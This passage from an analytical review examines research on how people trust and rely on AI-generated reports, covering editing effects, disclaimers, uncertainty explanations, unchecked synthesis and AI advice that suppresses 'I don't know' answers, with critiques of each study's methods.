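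This is the best reason to expect that wording can help, but it depends on the model having a good estimate to report. The earlier calibration tests found that stated confidence in a long task can be far too high, and faithful wording would then pass that overconfidence on to the reader. Even if each finding is worded well, the reader may misjudge the conclusion. The officer could understand that each finding is 95% likely, average those figures, and mistakenly conclude that the whole list is 95% likely to be correct.

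Editing can raise readers' trust in a text without any change in the evidence. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed 69 people with training in machine learning or a related subject three versions of research abstracts: the original, one edited by an AI model, and one the model wrote from the full paper. Participants were confident that they could tell the versions apart, but they couldn't do so reliably. They rated the edited versions highest for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness, and the fully AI-written ones lowest.

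The model produced the edited versions from the original abstracts alone, so it had no new evidence to add, and the extra trust must have come from the writing. The ratings also depended on who people thought had written an abstract, whether or not they were right. Good writing could also make readers trust a report's last paragraph more, and that paragraph is usually the most carefully written.

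### Whether disclaimers make readers overconfident

In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) tested a general disclaimer like those chatbots display. Todkar claims in the subtitle that AI disclaimers "create overconfidence in high-stakes decisions". In the experiment, 52 people read short paragraphs of advice on finance, medicine and wellness, and AI, and gave 378 sets of ratings. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and the others had one in small text at the end, in bold at the end or in a banner at the top. The disclaimer on the AI paragraphs warned that the information might be inaccurate or incomplete.

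Average trust was 3.94 on a scale from 1 to 5. It was highest for medicine (4.15) and about the same for finance (3.85) and AI (3.84). Todkar doesn't break trust down by type of disclaimer, only people's ratings of how much the disclaimer had influenced them:

| Disclaimer | Number of ratings | Average influence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 3.12 |
| Small text at the end | 99 | 3.23 |
| Bold text at the end | 86 | 3.40 |
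| Banner at the top | 94 | 3.26 |

The differences are not statistically significant. In the first row, people rated the influence of a disclaimer at 3.12 even though there was none, which casts doubt on the whole measure. They may have been thinking of disclaimers on earlier paragraphs, since each person saw about ten, or just chosen the middle of the scale.

These data don't support the subtitle's claim that disclaimers create overconfidence. Todkar would have to show that people trusted the paragraphs more with a disclaimer than without one, and more than the paragraphs deserved. The paper reports neither comparison. Todkar bases the claim on written comments, including one from a respondent who felt more confident because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. That reaction is plausible, and a larger experiment could test for it.

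The paper also suggests that people have learned to ignore banners, because the banner on AI paragraphs had an average influence of 3.11, compared with 3.12 for no disclaimer. That difference of 0.01 is not evidence for the claim.

The experiment shows that readers can have high trust in paragraphs with disclaimers, since nearly three-quarters of the ratings were for such paragraphs. Trust might have been higher or lower without the disclaimers.

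### Explaining the verdict or explaining the doubt

A system can also explain its verdict or its uncertainty about that verdict. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested both kinds of explanation on 208 people, who each looked at eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, an AI system gave a verdict of true or false and a percentage for its certainty. Participants could also open the two documents behind the verdict. One group got explanations of the verdict, another got explanations of which passages agreed or conflicted and how that affected the system's certainty, and a third got no real explanation.

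Participants had five minutes per claim to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. The researchers first planned to ask participants whether each claim was true, but in a trial run people read the documents and paid little attention to the AI. The final version is closer to the purchasing officer's position, because she also has to decide whether the system's answer is good enough to act on.

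Participants in Warren and colleagues' study overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful source of information, whichever explanation they had seen and whether the AI was right or wrong, certain or uncertain. The researchers had expected explanations of uncertainty to be the more useful kind. Participants also tried to judge how reliable the sources were, even though the researchers had removed the source names.

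People who got an explanation used the documents less, though they went back to them when the explanation seemed weak or flawed. Those who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied more on the documents. So a fluent explanation of why the supplier passes might lead the officer to check less, and the officers most likely to check are those who already have doubts.

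Having only two documents, each one click away, helped. In an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues cite, the sources were links to other websites, and people opened at least one only 22–28% of the time. An officer with 20 findings and perhaps 40 documents won't read them all, so the system should show the most important passages beside the conclusion.

### Trust in a synthesis that nobody has checked

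Surveys measure trust, which is an attitude, but not reliance, which is what people do. The two can differ, since an officer with a deadline may act on a report that she doesn't much trust, and a careful officer may recheck a report that she trusts completely.

Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, surveyed 63 people who had spent about 15 minutes with CoSLR, a system that helps researchers write literature reviews. It searches for papers, analyses them and drafts a report, and the user has to approve its work at three points. Participants rated how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Twenty-two gave a high rating (4 or 5 out of 5), 22 were neutral and 19 gave a low rating. The average was 3.02, the lowest for any of the positively worded questions.

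These figures suggest that a third of users trust unchecked AI synthesis and two-thirds do not. Nearly 70% also wanted more chances to intervene manually. People who expected the system to save them more time tended to trust it more, though the correlation was modest (0.30) and may reflect a general liking for AI. High trust was somewhat more common among non-researchers (43.5%) than researchers (30.0%), but the groups were too small to establish a difference.

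Islam and colleagues did not measure how accurate the reports were, so the 22 people with high trust may have been right to trust them. They also didn't observe whether anyone skipped a check, and some participants may have taken "additional" to mean checks beyond the three required ones. A more definite problem is that a user can pass each required check with a single click. If a hospital required an officer to approve the conclusion before it went to the board, the record of her approval would be the same whether or not she had read the evidence.

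### What people do when an AI offers an answer

The most direct evidence on reliance comes from experiments that received news coverage in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reported that access to AI cut "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%.

The figures are from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), which describes five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some people could also get an answer from an AI model. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions and a model that nearly always got them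 wrong, so that a willingness to follow the AI couldn't simply reflect good advice.

The three pairs of numbers in the news describe different groups of people. The fall from 44% to 3% is from the second experiment and is the largest in the five experiments. The accuracy figures combine several experiments, and the confidence figures are from a third group, whose "I don't know" answers fell from 17% to 1%. However, the direction of each change was the same every time. The table gives the results of the last three experiments, in which some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

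| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, confidence rated | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| AI on request, frequent reminders of stakes | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI answer always shown | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
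| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, the lower accuracy among those with AI means that some of them gave up right answers they would otherwise have found. With money at stake, their accuracy rose by five to seven percentage points, and they asked the AI less often where they had a choice. But in the experiment with frequent reminders, these rates work out to an average loss of about 36 cents over six questions for people with AI and about 3 cents for those without, when they would have lost nothing by answering "I don't know" to every question.

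Without AI or money at stake, people's average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 and they got 28% of the questions right, so on average they judged their own knowledge fairly well. With AI, their average confidence was 75.9, but they got 10% right. When a right answer gains 10 cents and a wrong one loses 10, answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence. Average confidence with AI and money at stake was 73.5, so people's decision to answer generally fitted their confidence, but that confidence was too high.

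Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain the results, because the advice was usually wrong. This seems too strong, because although the design guaranteed bad advice, people had no easy way to recognize it. Someone who has mostly had good answers from chatbots may have reasonable grounds to accept another. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether people would stop answering "I don't know" as readily if the AI were usually right, in which case the change would often be an improvement. Stronger models frequently answered most of these questions correctly, so the fall in accuracy isn't typical of AI advice.

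The last experiment most resembles a research report, because a report includes its conclusion whether or not the reader asked for it. After reading "the supplier meets all 20 requirements", the officer may be less inclined to tell the board that the hospital doesn't yet know enough to decide. The experiments didn't compare plain answers with hedged ones, so they can't show whether "about 75%" would have left more people willing to say that they didn't know.

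None of the experiments in this section gave people a confidence figure for each finding and then asked them about the report as a whole. A direct test could use the supplier report. One group of purchasing officers would see the 20 findings with 95% beside each, another would also see 36% beside the conclusion, and a third would see no figures. All three groups would estimate the chance that every finding is true, then decide whether to pay for a recheck before ordering the pumps. In the first group, an answer near 95% would suggest that people average the findings, and one near 60% would match the guesses about marbles. Comparing the groups' recheck decisions would show whether seeing the 36% changes what officers do as well as what they believe.
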